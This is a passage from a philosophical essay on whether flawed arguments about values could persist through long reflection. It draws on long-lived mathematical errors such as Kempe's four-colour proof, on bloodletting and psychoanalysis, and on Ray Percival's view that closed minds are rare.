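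He did identify a practical danger that doesn't depend on one. People who are sure of their values can tell their AI systems to block any message that might change them, while people who think they still have something to learn must remain open to persuasion. Over a long period, the confident would mostly keep their views, and some of the open-minded would eventually meet an argument that made them confident too. The final consensus could favour whichever views discouraged further thought, whatever their merit.

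People can find some errors about values without settling whether morality is objective. Values often rest on factual beliefs, which can be false, as when someone opposes a medical treatment because they wrongly think it causes pain. A conclusion is also suspect if it depends on the order in which someone read the arguments. Suppose Clara reads two essays and becomes convinced that only total happiness matters, but would have rejected that view had she read them in the opposite order. The order has no bearing on the arguments' merit, so something else must have influenced her. Her reasoning was therefore unreliable, though this doesn't show which conclusion is right.

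A test that varies the order of arguments would not catch an exploit that works in any order. To call such an exploit a mistake, a critic would need an account of what makes a change of values legitimate, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Christiano's test for wrongful persuasion would also miss an argument that still looks sound however closely people examine its effect on them. Such arguments would be the most likely to remain persuasive under long scrutiny, and their effects would be the hardest to distinguish from moral progress.

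### Errors that lasted in mathematics

Mathematics provides clear test cases, because mathematicians can often prove that a published argument was wrong. A well-known case concerns the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

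Kempe imagined a map with one region left to colour, whose five neighbours already used all four colours. To free a colour for it, he used what are now called *Kempe chains*, connected groups of regions in just two colours. Swapping the two colours throughout a chain never creates a clash. Kempe argued that if one swap did not free a colour, two would. Each swap causes no clash on its own, but the chains can be tangled so that making both leaves two neighbouring regions with the same colour. In 1890, Percy Heawood showed a map on which this happens.

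The error was subtle, but once Heawood had described it, anyone could confirm it by checking his map. Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used Kempe chains in the first correct proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. So Kempe's argument had considerable merit as well as a true conclusion.

Other errors lasted much longer.

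| Claim | Published | Someone showed it was wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Gian Francesco Malfatti's way of fitting three circles into a triangle to cover the most area | 1803 | 1930 |
| Charles Little's rule for telling knots apart | 1900 | 1974 |
| Josip Plemelj's solution to one of David Hilbert's famous problems | 1908 | 1989 |
| Henri Dulac's partial solution to another of Hilbert's problems | 1923 | About 1980 |
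| Francesco Severi's theorem about curved surfaces | 1934 | 1968 |

These dates show how long each error went unnoticed, not how much scrutiny it survived. Suppose each careful reader has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, so it takes five readers on average to find it. If the paper gets one careful reader every ten years, the flaw will last about 50 years. If it gets a hundred a year, the flaw will last only a few weeks. The list also includes only errors that somebody eventually found.

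The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky thought that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. In his own case, Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that the main result of a paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and persuaded each other that it didn't apply, and Voevodsky was not convinced by Simpson's argument until 2013.

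The Italian school of algebraic geometry, which studied curves and surfaces defined by equations, is a more worrying case because the error spread through a whole community. In the first half of the twentieth century, its members gradually accepted looser proofs, and many of their papers stated theorems imprecisely or proved them incompletely. Severi, one of its leaders, claimed in 1946 that a surface of degree six has at most 52 of a certain kind of sharp point, when the true maximum is 65. Later mathematicians needed decades to rebuild the subject with stricter methods and find out which results were true. Checking a proof by the school's usual standards would not have helped its members, because those standards had loosened. A long reflection on ethics could go wrong in the same way if its participants gradually lowered their standards for what counts as a good reason.

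The Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed, is a more encouraging example. After Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the question in 1939, several mathematicians published supposed proofs of the conjecture, and Anatoli Vitushkin found gaps in many of them. In 2026, Levent Alpöge found a counterexample showing that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Mathematicians had therefore rejected bad arguments for a false conclusion while many still thought the conclusion might be true. They could do this because, unlike moral philosophers, they agreed on what a complete proof is.

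### Doctrines that held educated people

Some doctrines outside mathematics have kept educated followers for many generations despite being badly wrong. European doctors bled their patients from ancient times until well into the nineteenth century, though they were often intelligent, discussed their cases and had strong reasons to want their patients to recover. But bleeding is poor evidence that a bad argument can keep fooling careful reasoners. Most patients with common illnesses recovered anyway, and hardly anybody compared those who had been bled with those who hadn't. In the 1830s, the French doctor Pierre Louis counted cases of pneumonia and found that bleeding did much less good than doctors believed. The practice then declined slowly. The error lasted mostly because doctors had no method of checking it, so better arguments among them might have made little difference.

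Psychoanalysis is a harder case because its followers debated it constantly and had unusually good defences. Freud first taught that repressed sexual desire caused all neuroses. Soldiers in the First World War developed neuroses that didn't fit this theory, and according to Boudry, Freud could keep it only by widening the idea of desire to include a general self-love. He also held that an unmeasurable "quantitative factor" decides who falls ill, and admitted that analysts could infer it only afterwards. These moves helped a doctrine that explained nearly everything keep its appeal to clever people for decades.

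It is still unclear how much of the theory's success came from its arguments. Analysts had to go through a long analysis themselves, often with a senior analyst who could influence their career. A trainee who doubted the theory risked losing a livelihood and a circle of friends. Critics outside the profession rejected the theory from the beginning, which would not have happened if its arguments could exploit nearly all careful reasoners.

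A doctrine can also survive even if everyone who believes it eventually stops. Suppose members of a school see through its arguments after ten years on average, but each convinces one newcomer first. The school will last as long as there are newcomers, and to an outside observer the doctrine would seem to have survived centuries of scrutiny. During a long reflection, this would be much less dangerous than an argument that fools the same people indefinitely, provided that former believers could explain to newcomers why they had left.

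### Can a doctrine seal itself off completely?

Ray Percival, a philosopher influenced by Karl Popper, argues in *The Myth of the Closed Mind* (2012) that minds closed to argument are rare if they exist at all. He thinks people can't help correcting an error once they are aware of it. They can choose whether to read an argument, but can't choose to be unmoved by one they have understood. He asks readers to test this by sincerely trying to believe that the moon is made of cheese. He thinks evolution gave people biases, but also made them curious, respectful of logic and sensitive to how the world is, and so able to correct those biases.

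He adds that anyone who wants to spread a doctrine faces a trade-off between protecting it from criticism and making it attractive. A doctrine that makes no definite claims can't be refuted, but it explains nothing, so people have little reason to adopt it. One that explains a great deal attracts followers but gives critics something to attack. On this view, even communism and small sects such as Scientology are vulnerable to argument, though he accepts that doctrines can do a lot of damage before they fall.

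Percival also gives ordinary reasons why doctrines look more closed than they are. A complicated doctrine takes a long time to understand well enough to criticise. People are ashamed to admit they were wrong, or are under pressure to conform. A movement may keep its original vocabulary after it has changed its beliefs, which hides how much critics have influenced it.

The trade-off seems real, and it is a good reason to doubt that any doctrine can be completely immune to criticism. But people can partly avoid it with the motte-and-bailey tactic, using the exciting version of a doctrine to recruit and the modest one to defend it. Even if people correct the errors they notice, an exploit can last because it works by keeping its flaw from being noticed. Unlike the cheese test, it doesn't require anyone to believe at will, because the argument makes the false conclusion look true. And observation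 can correct a belief about the moon much more easily than a belief about whether a larger population is better.

If a doctrine loses 1% of its followers each year and gains none, half will have left after 69 years and about 95% after three centuries. A long reflection lasting several hundred years would allow time for this, but recruitment could cancel the loss, and an irreversible decision in the first fifty years would come before most followers had left. Percival's argument therefore supports waiting much more strongly than it supports trusting whatever people agree on at a particular moment.

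It is hard to tell from the historical record why a doctrine survived. If people believed it through ordinary error, they should give it up when shown the flaw. If they believed it because of social pressure, they should lose interest when they leave the group. If it exploited careful reasoning, it should keep persuading people who met it alone, had nothing to gain from it and studied its best critics. Histories rarely record how many such people there were. Scott Alexander's encounter with Velikovsky is fairly close to such a case, since he was alone with the books and read the rebuttals too.
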